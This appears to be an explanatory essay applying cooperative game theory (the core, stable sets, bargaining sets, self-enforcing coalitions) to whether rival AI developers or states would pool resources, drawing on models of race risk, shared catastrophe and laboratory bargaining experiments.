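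The development of the atomic bomb shows how beliefs about decisiveness can change. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty fell, the United States spent far more on the bomb and less on safety relative to performance. This fits the model, but the same change could have happened because a usable weapon was getting closer during a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

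### Prizes that partners can share

Someone who calls a race winner-take-all may believe that a small lead is enough to win it, that partners can't share the prize without each getting less, or that their own side will win. Any of these beliefs can be true without the others. The term *decisive strategic advantage* refers to what the winner gets, a lead large enough to dominate all others, and leaves open how reliably the developer with the most compute would reach it first.

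A prize is *rival* if each holder has less of it when more parties share it. Money is rival, since three partners who split a billion dollars equally get a third of a billion each. Knowledge of how to cure a disease is non-rival, since one country can use it without leaving less for another.

If joint success is worth as much to each partner as sole success, no pair gains by excluding the third developer. Each member of the full pool gets 1 for certain. Members of a pair get 1 if the pair wins and less if it loses, so they can at best match what they had in the pool. The core is therefore non-empty at every m, however much the developers dislike losing.

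Many prizes fall between these extremes. A pair blocks the equal split when its chance of winning is greater than

(value to each when three share) / (value to each when two share).

| Type of prize | Value to each of two | Value to each of three | Core is empty when m exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rival | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Partly rival | 0.71 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| Slightly rival | 0.84 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
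| Non-rival | 1 | 1 | never |

Control over a powerful AI system is a rival prize. If three partners each hold a third of the votes, any two can outvote the third every time. A partner's share may therefore be worth much less than a third of full control, unless it has a veto. A promise to share the benefits of AI does little for a developer or state that wants to decide how others use AI.

The same technology can offer both a prize that partners can share and one that they can't. A company that wants a new drug to exist gets the same result whether it discovers the drug alone or with partners, but a company that wants to be the sole owner of the patent would lose that by sharing it.

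Enmity can help hold a pool together even when the prize is fully rival, because a developer that leaves the pool risks losing to an outsider, a risk it avoids by staying. Suppose that losing to an outsider reduces each developer's payoff by e beyond the missed prize, but that sharing with partners carries no such penalty. A pair then blocks the equal split only if 2ᵐ is greater than 2 + 6e. With no enmity, the core is empty when m exceeds 1, but with an enmity of 1, it is empty only when m exceeds 3.

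A developer with high enmity only wants to avoid losing, so unlike a developer that wants to be ahead, it gains nothing from leaving the third developer behind. This gives it a reason to pool with the third developer, but high decisiveness weakens that reason, because a pair that is almost sure to win has little to fear from the developer it leaves out.

### When everyone expects to win

Optimism can prevent a deal even when the core is not empty. Suppose m is 1 and the prize is fully rival, so each of three equal developers would win a three-way race with probability 1/3. If each believes its own chance is 1/2, none will accept less than half the prize. Together they demand 1.5 times the prize, so no division can satisfy them all.

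Each developer would rather compete alone, so this pool can break up without any pair forming. The same can happen with only two developers: if each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, their claims add up to 1.2 prizes. When two players produce more together than apart, there is always a split both would accept if they agree about what each could get alone, but there may not be one if they disagree.

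The three developers could reach a deal if pooling also produced other gains worth at least half the prize, enough to make up the difference. They could also reach one easily if they were all pessimistic. If each put its chance of winning at 1/4, together they would claim only 3/4 of the prize and could bargain over the rest.

Pessimism doesn't always lead to cooperation in practice. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in developing intercontinental missiles. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that it learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. A state that thinks it is behind may race harder if it believes it can catch up or doubts that its rival would keep to an agreement.

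Optimism doesn't prevent pooling if the prize is non-rival, because even a developer that was certain to win alone would expect 1, the same as it gets from a pool. With a rival prize, the developers may be able to narrow their disagreement about who would win by comparing evidence, for example if each is optimistic because it has seen only its own test results. They can't easily settle it with a bet, because the race never takes place if they pool.

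### Why rivals form alliances at all

The calculations so far assume that a pair competes as effectively as a single developer with twice the resources. Economists who study contests have found that a pair may do much worse, because each ally decides how hard to work and the allies may still have to fight over the prize.

*Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2002) models three players who compete for a prize worth 1 by choosing how much effort to make, where more effort raises a player's chance of winning but also lowers its payoff. Two of them can form an alliance, fight the third and, if they win, fight each other for the prize. With three equal players, each expects a payoff of 0.22 if they all fight separately. If two ally, each ally expects 0.15 and the outsider expects 0.41. The two allies together win the first fight 46% of the time.

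The allies make less than half as much effort as they would alone, because a second fight follows, which makes victory worth less to them, and because each can rely on the other's effort. Esteban and Sákovics also tried every division of power among the three players and found none in which two players both wanted to ally. Partners who care about each other's success do better, but the alliance never makes them better off than fighting separately. The disadvantage disappears only when their interests coincide completely, so that the prize is non-rival between them.

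Bloch calls this result the "paradox of alliance formation", a name he takes from the economist Kai Konrad. If a pair is this weak, it poses little threat to a pool of all three. Esteban and Sákovics conclude that the usual assumption of superadditivity is "suspect" in conflicts where players can't sign binding contracts.

But the same problem affects the full pool. If three developers can't agree in advance on how to divide the prize, they will have to fight over it, and each can expect only the 0.22 it would get without a pool. A fair comparison must allow binding contracts to both the pair and the pool, or to neither.

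In *The Collective Action Problem*, Cheikbossian (2009) analyses two groups that spend money to compete for a prize. Each group's share of the prize is proportional to its spending, and its members divide that share equally without competing again. The table applies these rules to three players and a prize worth 1, and shows payoffs after subtracting spending.

| Arrangement | Each partner | Outsider |
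|---|---|---|
| All three compete separately | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Two ally, but each chooses its own spending | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Two ally and agree on their spending | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| All three pool and don't compete | 0.33 | none |

Two developers who sign a binding contract gain a little, but the third gains more. The pair gets only 0.25 in total, far less than the 0.67 its members get in the full pool, so the core is non-empty. When all three compete separately, they spend the equivalent of two-thirds of the prize, and pooling saves that money.

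Higher decisiveness makes leaving less attractive when groups choose how much to spend, whereas it made leaving more attractive in the earlier calculation, where resources were fixed. If the groups' shares depend on their spending raised to the power m, a pair that acts as one expects a payoff of 0.25 at m = 1 but zero at m = 2, because both sides spend so much.

Which calculation fits better depends on how much developers could save by not competing. If they have already built their data centres and would run them at full capacity anyway, pooling saves little and the fixed-resource calculation fits better. If a pool would let them cancel a costly race to build more, they have much more to lose by breaking it up. Developers may well be in between, with some costs already sunk and others still avoidable.

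Other models also favour the full pool, because its members can share the prize without wasting resources on conflict. Bloch observes that economists therefore have to explain why universal peace doesn't always prevail. One explanation is that the prize may be indivisible or the winners unable to commit to a division. *Sequential formation of alliances in survival contests* shows that if allies' efforts also strongly complement each other, the players form exactly two alliances of unequal size, the larger one first. Developers that each had something the others lacked, such as chips, data or expertise, might form two rival blocs.

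Smaller alliances can form for other reasons. Konrad and Kovenock (2008), in *The Alliance Formation Puzzle and Capacity Constraints*, show that players may ally if their budgets are limited, but not too severely. Garfinkel (2004) finds that alliances can reduce the overall severity of conflict enough to be worth forming, even though the allies must later compete for what they have won. The Soviet Union and the United States fought Nazi Germany together despite knowing that their interests were opposed.

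People also cooperate more than these models predict. In the experiments in *Brothers in Arms* (2010), allies free-rode on each other much less than theory implies, even when they had no contact and didn't play repeatedly. Their solidarity could vanish once they had beaten the outside enemy, but expecting to fight over the prize later didn't reduce their effort beforehand. If developers behave similarly, a pair that leaves a pool will be a stronger competitor than the alliance models suggest, and the full pool will be harder to keep together.

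## Shared danger as a reason to pool

A race for a single prize is constant-sum if one competitor is certain to win it. If the race can also end in a catastrophe for everyone, the payoffs no longer add up to a fixed total, because all the competitors gain from avoiding the catastrophe. If the danger is large enough, the competitors can have a stable way to divide a prize they would otherwise fight over.

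### How much danger restores the core

In the majority game, any two of three developers are sure to win a prize worth 1, and the core is empty. Now suppose that a race between a pair and the third developer ends in catastrophe with probability r, the *race risk*, and that a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. A pool of all three has no rival to outrun, so we assume for now that it avoids the danger completely.

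The pool is still worth 1, but a pair that leaves is worth only 1 − r. The developer left out gets nothing, so the two sides together get 1 − r, which is less than 1. The game is therefore no longer constant-sum when r is above zero.

A small risk isn't enough to create a core, though. Under the equal split a pair already has 2/3 of the prize, and it will leave if 1 − r is more than that, so the core is non-empty only when r is at least 1/3. The race risk works in the same way as a charge for leaving, and 1/3 is also the smallest such charge that stabilises the majority game.

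With n equal developers, any q of whom are enough to win, the same comparison gives

r ≥ 1 − q/n.

If winning takes three out of five developers, the race risk must be at least 2/5, and if it takes a bare majority of a very large group, the risk must be nearly 1/2. If it takes four out of five, 1/5 is enough, because four developers already hold most of the prize. The required risk is also lower when the race is less decisive. For example, if a pair of the three developers would win only 80% of the time, a race risk of 1/6 is enough.

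So far a catastrophe has been no worse than losing. If it also costs each developer C, measured in units of the whole prize, a pair that leaves expects (1 − r) − 2rC. The condition for three players is then 3(1 − r − 2rC) ≤ 2, or

r ≥ 1/(3(1 + 2C)).

A race risk of 1/9 is enough if each developer would lose as much in the catastrophe as the whole prize is worth, and 3% is enough if each would lose five times that much.

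These figures depend heavily on the pool being safe, but three developers who build a dangerous technology together may still lose control of it. If pooling removes only a fraction a of the race risk, the condition becomes r ≥ 1/(1 + 2a(1 + 3C)). The table shows the race risk needed for a core to exist.

| Share of the risk that pooling removes | C = 0 | C = 1 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 11% | 3% |
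| Half | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A tenth | 83% | 56% | 24% |
| None | no core | no core | no core |

The bottom row holds for any race risk below 100%, however bad the catastrophe. If the pool is as dangerous as the race, a pair faces the same chance of the same loss whether it stays or leaves, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its choice.

### Where the race risk comes from

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) derives the risk from the developers' own choices. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race between two states, each team chooses a safety level s, its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins, and its score is its capability minus its safety, c − s. Here the team with the highest score always wins, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ.

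The payoffs are also the same: 1 for a safe win, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity, e, is at most 1, at which a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium all the teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε has two effects to weigh:

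1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains sεe/μ.
2. If it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

The two balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Halving the enmity, e, reduces these risks to 0%, 33% and 60%.

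Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capability increases the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) as long as μ is below en − e + 1. If every team knows every team's capability, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) as long as μ is below e. For two teams with μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. In 2013 they thought that teams were close to having no information, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. That assumption is less plausible for companies that test their models against each other's.

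Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less danger. If all the teams merge, the single team that remains has no reason to skimp on safety. But a partial merger can increase the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from three teams to two raises the risk from 0.9% to 2.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best team is more likely to be weak when there are fewer teams. This result assumes that merging doesn't make a team more capable, but pooling compute and researchers presumably would.

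### Enmity pulls in both directions

Enmity can help a pool if its members only mind losing to outsiders. But a developer that dislikes its rivals may also mind sharing control of an AI system with them, which would give it a reason to keep the number of partners small.

The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model extend naturally to shared control. Let a developer lose e multiplied by the share of control that others hold. After a success, each member of a three-way pool gets 1 − 2e/3 and each member of a pair gets 1 − e/2. If a pair always beats the third developer, it will leave unless

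r ≥ e/(6 − 3e).

Enmity (e) therefore raises the race risk needed to hold the pool together, from 0 when e is 0 to 1/3 when e is 1. But it also raises the actual risk, because hostile rivals take fewer safety precautions. The last two columns of the table use the formula for two teams with no information, 1 − μ/(2e).

| Enmity (e) | Race risk needed for a core | Race risk when μ = 1 | Race risk when μ = 1.5 |
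|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 25% |

When μ is 1, the core is empty at the two lower levels of enmity and non-empty at the two higher ones. Mildly hostile rivals would race carefully, so a pair risks little by leaving. When μ is 1.5, the race is never dangerous enough to deter a pair from leaving, so the core is empty in every row.

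Combining the two calculations is a little rough, because two teams in the original model are evenly matched, while here the pair always wins. But an even match would give the same threshold, because a single developer that left the pool would then have a one-half chance of sole control, which is worth as much to it as a certain half share.

This does not make enmity desirable, because if the pool failed for some other reason, developers who were more hostile to each other would be in a much more dangerous race.

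### When the damage cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a worse disaster may not make developers more careful if it hurts the developer that waits just as much as the one that goes first.

The model has two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive tasks people can. The first to deploy it pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended, and it produces a value V. The follower gets a share S of that value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the AGI isn't aligned, each player loses D. The payoffs are

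leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to go first once the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The damage term is the same in both payoffs, so D cancels and the trigger is V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

For example, suppose I = 1, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 10. A player will deploy once V passes 1.25, but deploying first has a positive expected value only when V is above 3.75. If V is 2, going first is worth −1.4 and going second is worth −2. Each player therefore rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss, and both would be better off if neither deployed. Raising D to 20 changes the payoffs to −3.4 and −4, but the advantage of going first is still 0.6. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. With D at 10, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 6.25.

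The result gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Going first then has an extra benefit equal to D times the difference between a player's own chance of success and its rival's, so the players who fear disaster most could be the quickest to deploy. For example, if a player puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the trigger falls from 1.25 to about 0.63 when D is 5, and to zero when D is 10.

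The argument assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will, with the same chance of disaster. Tan states that the race is already under way. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by contrast, the players choose beforehand whether to cooperate. As Tan describes their result, cooperation becomes stable when misalignment risk outweighs the first mover's advantage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

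Tan's cancellation is the two-player version of the bottom row of the earlier table, where the pool was as dangerous as the race. The damage matters again when the players can choose between a dangerous race and a safer alternative. Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they don't change the payoffs, and instead proposes making the first mover liable for unsafe deployment or requiring it to share the prize.

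### Holding back out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, model two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a state that pauses wins, there is none. (A state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" in the model is closer to slow development with full precautions.)

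A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. W is the *winner's advantage*, and when W is 1, the winner takes everything. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states, who races, and σ, the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is low, a small lead nearly always wins.

These numbers determine which of four strategic worlds the states are in. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each state does best by making the same choice as the other, whether that is pausing or racing. In "Safe Harmony", each pauses whatever the other does. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

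The table applies the formulas to two states that are level with each other. They race when C is below the first value, are in the Trust world when it is between the two values, and both pause when it is above the second.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both pausing becomes stable at C = | Pausing is best regardless at C = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
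| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Subversion requires a gap between the leader and the laggard. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. The laggard then races against a pausing leader when C is between about 1 and 3.7, because it would have only a 10% chance of winning if it paused too.

Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% risk, basing it loosely on surveys. In one survey of over 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Median estimates for extinction are closer to 5%. In the three-developer game with a race risk of 15%, a safe pool has a core if each developer would lose at least 0.6 times the prize in a catastrophe. If pooling removes only half the risk, that loss must be at least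 1.6 times the prize.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from two assumptions that people who want the United States to race usually make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing dangerous in three ways. First, a rival that sees such a system coming may attack to stop it. Second, a system able to overwhelm every army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to produce it would make control harder. Third, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country.

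They conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so even weak verification would be enough.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples is much less reassuring. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The more dangerous racing is, the less reliable verification has to be, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of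 control is.

### The parties have to believe in the danger

Whether a pool holds together depends on the risk its members expect, which may differ from the actual risk. In the majority game with C at 0 and a perfectly safe pool, a race risk of 1/3 is enough to hold the pool together if all three developers agree on it. If one of them thinks racing is safe, the other two must put the risk at 1/2 or more, because the sceptic demands a larger share to stay and they must fear the race enough to grant it.

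If two of the three developers think racing is safe, the core is empty unless the third dreads catastrophe itself and not only the loss of the prize. The two sceptics expect to win the whole prize by leaving together, so they will stay only if they get all of it between them. At least one of them would then have less than the whole prize, and a worried developer that cared only about the prize would have nothing to lose by offering that one a better deal. But if C is 1 for the worried developer and it puts the risk at 1/3, the division that gives it nothing and the sceptics half each is in the core. In effect, it gives up its share of the prize so that the other two will not race.

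Some evidence suggests that belief in the danger has spread. Roussel and colleagues point to a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, to the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed the same year, and to the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since. They infer that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. This evidence shows concern but doesn't measure how much of the winner's advantage a government would give up for safety. Another of their essays, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), treats whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question.

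Rivals may also disagree in good faith. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. The researchers also think that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a state that raced because it expected China to race could provoke a race when both would otherwise have held back.

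The pool must also be safer than the race, which modelers mostly assume. Roussel and colleagues treat pausing as perfectly safe, and acknowledge that a state that loses the race might still build its own system. A pool that included every leading developer would end the pressure to hurry, which is the source of danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It would not by itself solve the technical problem of controlling the AI, and it would do nothing about the concentration of power that worries Katzke and Futerman. A joint project might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, because it would have all its members' compute.

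### What two players can't show

An agreement between two players breaks only if one of them leaves, but among three, two can also leave together. If the race risk in the majority game is 20% and C is 0, no developer would leave the equal split alone, because it would be certain to lose to the other two. Two developers would leave together, however, because they would expect a combined 0.8, more than the 2/3 they have in the pool.

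Roussel and colleagues say they use two players because very few states have the computing power and talent to compete, and they expect more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Tan argues that the damage would still cancel out with many players, since it appears in everyone's payoff. That may be true for a player deciding whether to lead or follow, but it doesn't establish whether two players would leave a pool together. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's payoffs to any number of participants and covers deals between individual labs.

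Subgroups matter because one of the main alternatives to a global agreement is a coalition of democracies that builds superintelligence first. A two-player model has to treat that coalition as a single player. It can show whether the coalition would race against China, but not whether its members could agree on who controls the superintelligence, or whether China could draw one of them away with a better offer.

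## What happens when the core is empty

An empty core means that no division is stable, but it doesn't imply that the players will fail to pool their resources. Economists debating the Coase theorem disagreed over this inference. The theorem holds that people who can bargain at no cost and know who has which rights will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. For example, a laundry that loses more from a factory's smoke than the factory earns will pay the factory to close.

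### Two factories and a laundry

In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen challenged the theorem with an example of two polluting factories, A and B, and a laundry, C. The factories don't have to pay for the damage they cause. On their own, A makes $3,000 per period, B makes $8,000 and C makes $24,000.

| Who cooperates | Their joint profit | Profit of the firm left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
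| Nobody | none | none | $35,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 | $24,000 | $39,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $8,000 | $39,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $3,000 | $39,000 |
| All three (both factories close) | $40,000 | none | $40,000 |

In the example, each pair makes $4,000 more together than its members make alone, and all three together make $5,000 more. Satisfying every pair would take a total gain of $6,000, so the core is empty. The core is also empty for the three developers when a lone developer is worth 1, a pair 4.4 and the full pool 6.

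Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would keep making and breaking agreements and might never reach the efficient outcome, in which C pays both factories to close. They also found that the core is not empty if the factories are liable for the damage, so the outcome depends on who holds the rights.

Coase replied the same year in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, accepting the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He calculated what the firms would earn if B and C made a contract, then A and C, then A and B, and so on, with the partners in each new contract splitting the gain equally. He found that the firms' average profits stabilize even though the contracts keep changing.

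| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | $3,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Endless recontracting, on average | $4,333 | $9,333 | $25,333 |
| C pays A and B to close | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 |

All three firms do better in the last row than in the cycle, so they have a reason not to start it, though the reason is weaker for some than for others. If B and C leave the three-way deal, each gains $375 per period while their contract lasts. A then draws C away, and B drops to $8,000. Over the first round of three contracts, B comes out ahead only if its contract with C lasts more than five times as long as each of the next two. C comes out slightly ahead even if all three last equally long. The three-way deal therefore depends largely on B being too cautious to leave.

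Coase didn't insist on this argument. His stronger one is that real contracts last for a set time and include penalties. The factories could agree to pay C $10,000 each per period if they reopened, and C could agree to pay $20,000 to any firm it left out of a separate deal. Nobody would then gain by leaving. Much smaller penalties would be enough, since no pair can gain more than $750 by breaking the three-way deal in the table.

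A penalty protects a deal once the firms have signed it, but it doesn't determine which deal they sign. Suppose B and C sign a binding contract first. They are then sure of $36,000 together, and can gain up to another $1,000 by bringing A in. A will accept anything above $3,000 but can't get more than $4,000, well below the $4,750 it would have had in Coase's version. All three still cooperate and the outcome is efficient, but A gets less because it joined last. Developers who could sign binding contracts might likewise hurry to find a first partner.

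In *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, Vind (1992) took the Coase theorem to mean only that any equilibrium is efficient. An example with no equilibrium can't refute that claim, so Vind concluded that Aivazian and Callen had made a logical error. But the theorem then doesn't cover such cases, and he also criticised Coase for allowing the firms so many possible actions that no equilibrium could exist. Guaranteeing an equilibrium would generally require rules that stop small coalitions from doing what is best for them unless it also benefits everyone it affects. Vind considered such rules unrealistic and very hard to enforce.

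Coase also argued that studying a world without bargaining costs is useful only as a step towards studying the real world, which has them. Aivazian and Callen replied in 2003 that these costs can make an empty core worse, because an agreement among three parties is often much harder to negotiate than one between two. Suppose a two-way agreement costs $200 per period and a three-way agreement costs $600. The gain from full cooperation falls to $4,400, but satisfying every pair requires $5,700, so the shortfall grows from $1,000 to $1,300.

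The two economists later tested their claim in the laboratory. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, 2009) reports significantly more inefficient agreements and more rounds of cycling when the core was empty than when it wasn't, especially when the players' rights were unclear. So an empty core makes full cooperation harder but doesn't rule it out.

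### Who pools with whom

The majority game, in which any two of three players can take a prize of 1, has an empty core, but other theories still make predictions about it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for a *stable set* of divisions. A set is stable if no coalition can use one division in the set to block another, and every division outside the set is blocked by some division inside it.

The three equal two-way splits, (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), form a stable set. No two players both gain by moving from one of these splits to another. In any other division, at least two players have less than half, so those two both gain by pairing up and taking half each.

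Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as an accepted standard of behaviour. If the standard is that partners split equally, B should be wary when C offers it three-quarters of the prize, because C would keep only a quarter and A can offer C half. Under this standard, two of the players will share the prize, but it doesn't determine which two.

The game has other, less even-handed stable sets. In one kind, C is an outsider who gets a fixed share of less than half, possibly nothing. Everyone knows that share, but A and B can still bargain over the rest and divide it in any way.

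The *bargaining set*, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced in 1964, accounts for how players answer each other's threats. Suppose A and B have agreed to split the prize equally, and A threatens to join C, keeping 0.6 and giving C 0.4. B can offer C the same 0.4 and still have 0.6, so A's threat fails. But if A had 0.6 and B had 0.4, B could threaten to join C, keeping 0.45 and giving C 0.55. A couldn't match that offer without dropping to 0.45, so the threat would work. A pair's agreement is therefore in the bargaining set only if they split the prize equally.

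An equal split among all three players passes this test too. The bargaining set predicts how each possible team would divide what it has, but not which team will form. Gómez adds that it can be laborious to calculate, since a four-player game requires solving 150 systems of inequalities, and that economists have rarely applied it outside game theory.

The political scientist William Riker predicted in 1962 that when players compete for a fixed prize and can pay each other, they form coalitions only just large enough to win. Any further member would take a share of the prize without adding to it. In the majority game, two players would form a coalition and have no reason to admit the third.

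Riker's argument is weaker when the last member adds something. Suppose a lone developer makes 1, a pair makes 4.5 and all three together make 6. The core is empty, but a pair with a binding contract can admit the third developer for a share between 1 and 1.5, and all three gain. Full cooperation is therefore still a plausible result, though on poor terms for whoever joins last.

### Partners who can turn on each other

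Riker's prediction also assumes that the members of a winning pair can rely on each other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, study what happens when they can't. In their model, each player has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members'. Nobody can make a binding promise about shares or about keeping a partner. The game starts with everyone in the coalition and, under majority rule, goes as follows:

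1. A member picked at random proposes a group to keep, which must include itself.
2. The members of that group vote one after another, and anyone outside it counts as voting no.
3. If the yes votes carry more than half of the current coalition's power, the outsiders are out for good, and the survivors start again.
4. If the proposal fails, another member makes one.
5. The game ends when the coalition votes to keep everyone or when every member's proposal has failed. The survivors divide the prize by a fixed rule, for example in proportion to their power.

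A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup is both strong enough to take over and itself self-enforcing. Two players of unequal power fail this test, because the stronger one can throw the weaker one out. With three players of powers 3, 4 and 5, any two could exclude the third, but the stronger of the two would then throw out the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay together. Under Riker's argument, we would instead expect a coalition of the players with 3 and 4, the winning pair with the least combined power.

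Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a final coalition always exists. It is unique as long as no two coalitions have exactly the same power, and the players reach it after at most one round of exclusions.

This result depends largely on the fixed rule for dividing the prize. In the majority game, C can break up a pair by offering one of its members more, but in this model nobody would believe the offer. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the final coalition also corresponds to the core of a modified game in which only self-enforcing coalitions can secure high payoffs for their members. The core of this modified game is not empty because many threats to leave are no longer credible. The earlier version also cites evidence that parties in coalition governments get cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their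 seats, which makes a fixed rule more plausible, at least in politics.

When the players' powers are nearly equal, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. A coalition of four breaks up because three of its members can exclude the fourth and then stay together. A coalition of seven lasts because any majority that excluded the rest would have four, five or six members, and coalitions of those sizes are unstable.

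These sizes depend on small differences in power. If three players have equal power, two of them exclude the third, because neither member of the pair can then exclude the other. With powers of 32, 33 and 35, all three stay together, but with powers of 33, 33 and 34, the two equal players can exclude the strongest.

The majority required to exclude a member matters just as much. If it is more than 55% of the coalition's power, neither of two nearly equal partners can force out the other. The paper's formula then gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 as the sizes of coalitions that last, so three nearly equal members would shrink to two. A slight edge in compute probably wouldn't let one developer force out another, so the higher threshold may describe developers better. If so, three developers with similar resources would be more likely to end up as a pair.

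The most powerful player can be excluded too. If four players have powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones together outweigh the strongest and exclude it. None of them would side with it instead, because it could dominate any two of them afterwards. But with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest player is excluded.

Under majority rule, adding or removing one member always makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable. For example, a coalition whose members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 is stable. If the member with power 5 dies, the member with power 20 takes over. If the member with power 20 dies, the three weakest exclude the member with power 10. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this last case to the Soviet leadership after Stalin's death in March 1953. Lavrentiy Beria became the most powerful man in the country, and his colleagues overthrew him four months later.

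The model fits a ruling committee better than it fits competing companies. To keep the analysis manageable, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that excluded players can never return. A developer shut out of a research pool would still have its data centres and could approach the members with a new offer.

### What people do in the laboratory

At the University of Hawaii, 132 students played a simplified version of this game in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. The usual prize was $5. The model predicts that all three players will stay together every time, but they did in only about 30% of the early games and 40% of the later ones. In the first few games, at least half the groups ended with one player taking everything.

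The weakest player had good reason to be afraid. When it formed a pair it had proposed with the middle player, the middle player later excluded it 79% of the time. The students became more cautious with experience, and in final games with a $50 prize, more than 60% of groups stayed together. But the experiment had only 11 sessions, so the effect of the larger prize is uncertain.

In another experiment, three players bargained freely over who would join and how to divide the proceeds. They were much more likely to form the full coalition when the core was not empty, and the divisions they chose were often in the core. In a third experiment, where no outcome was stable and players could make counter-offers until they agreed, pairs were the most common result and became more common over time. Both pairs and trios chose an equal split more often than any other division. These results come close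 to the equal two-way splits predicted by the stable set, a theory that Funaki, Sol and Willinger tested with a three-person game in *Equal division among the few*.

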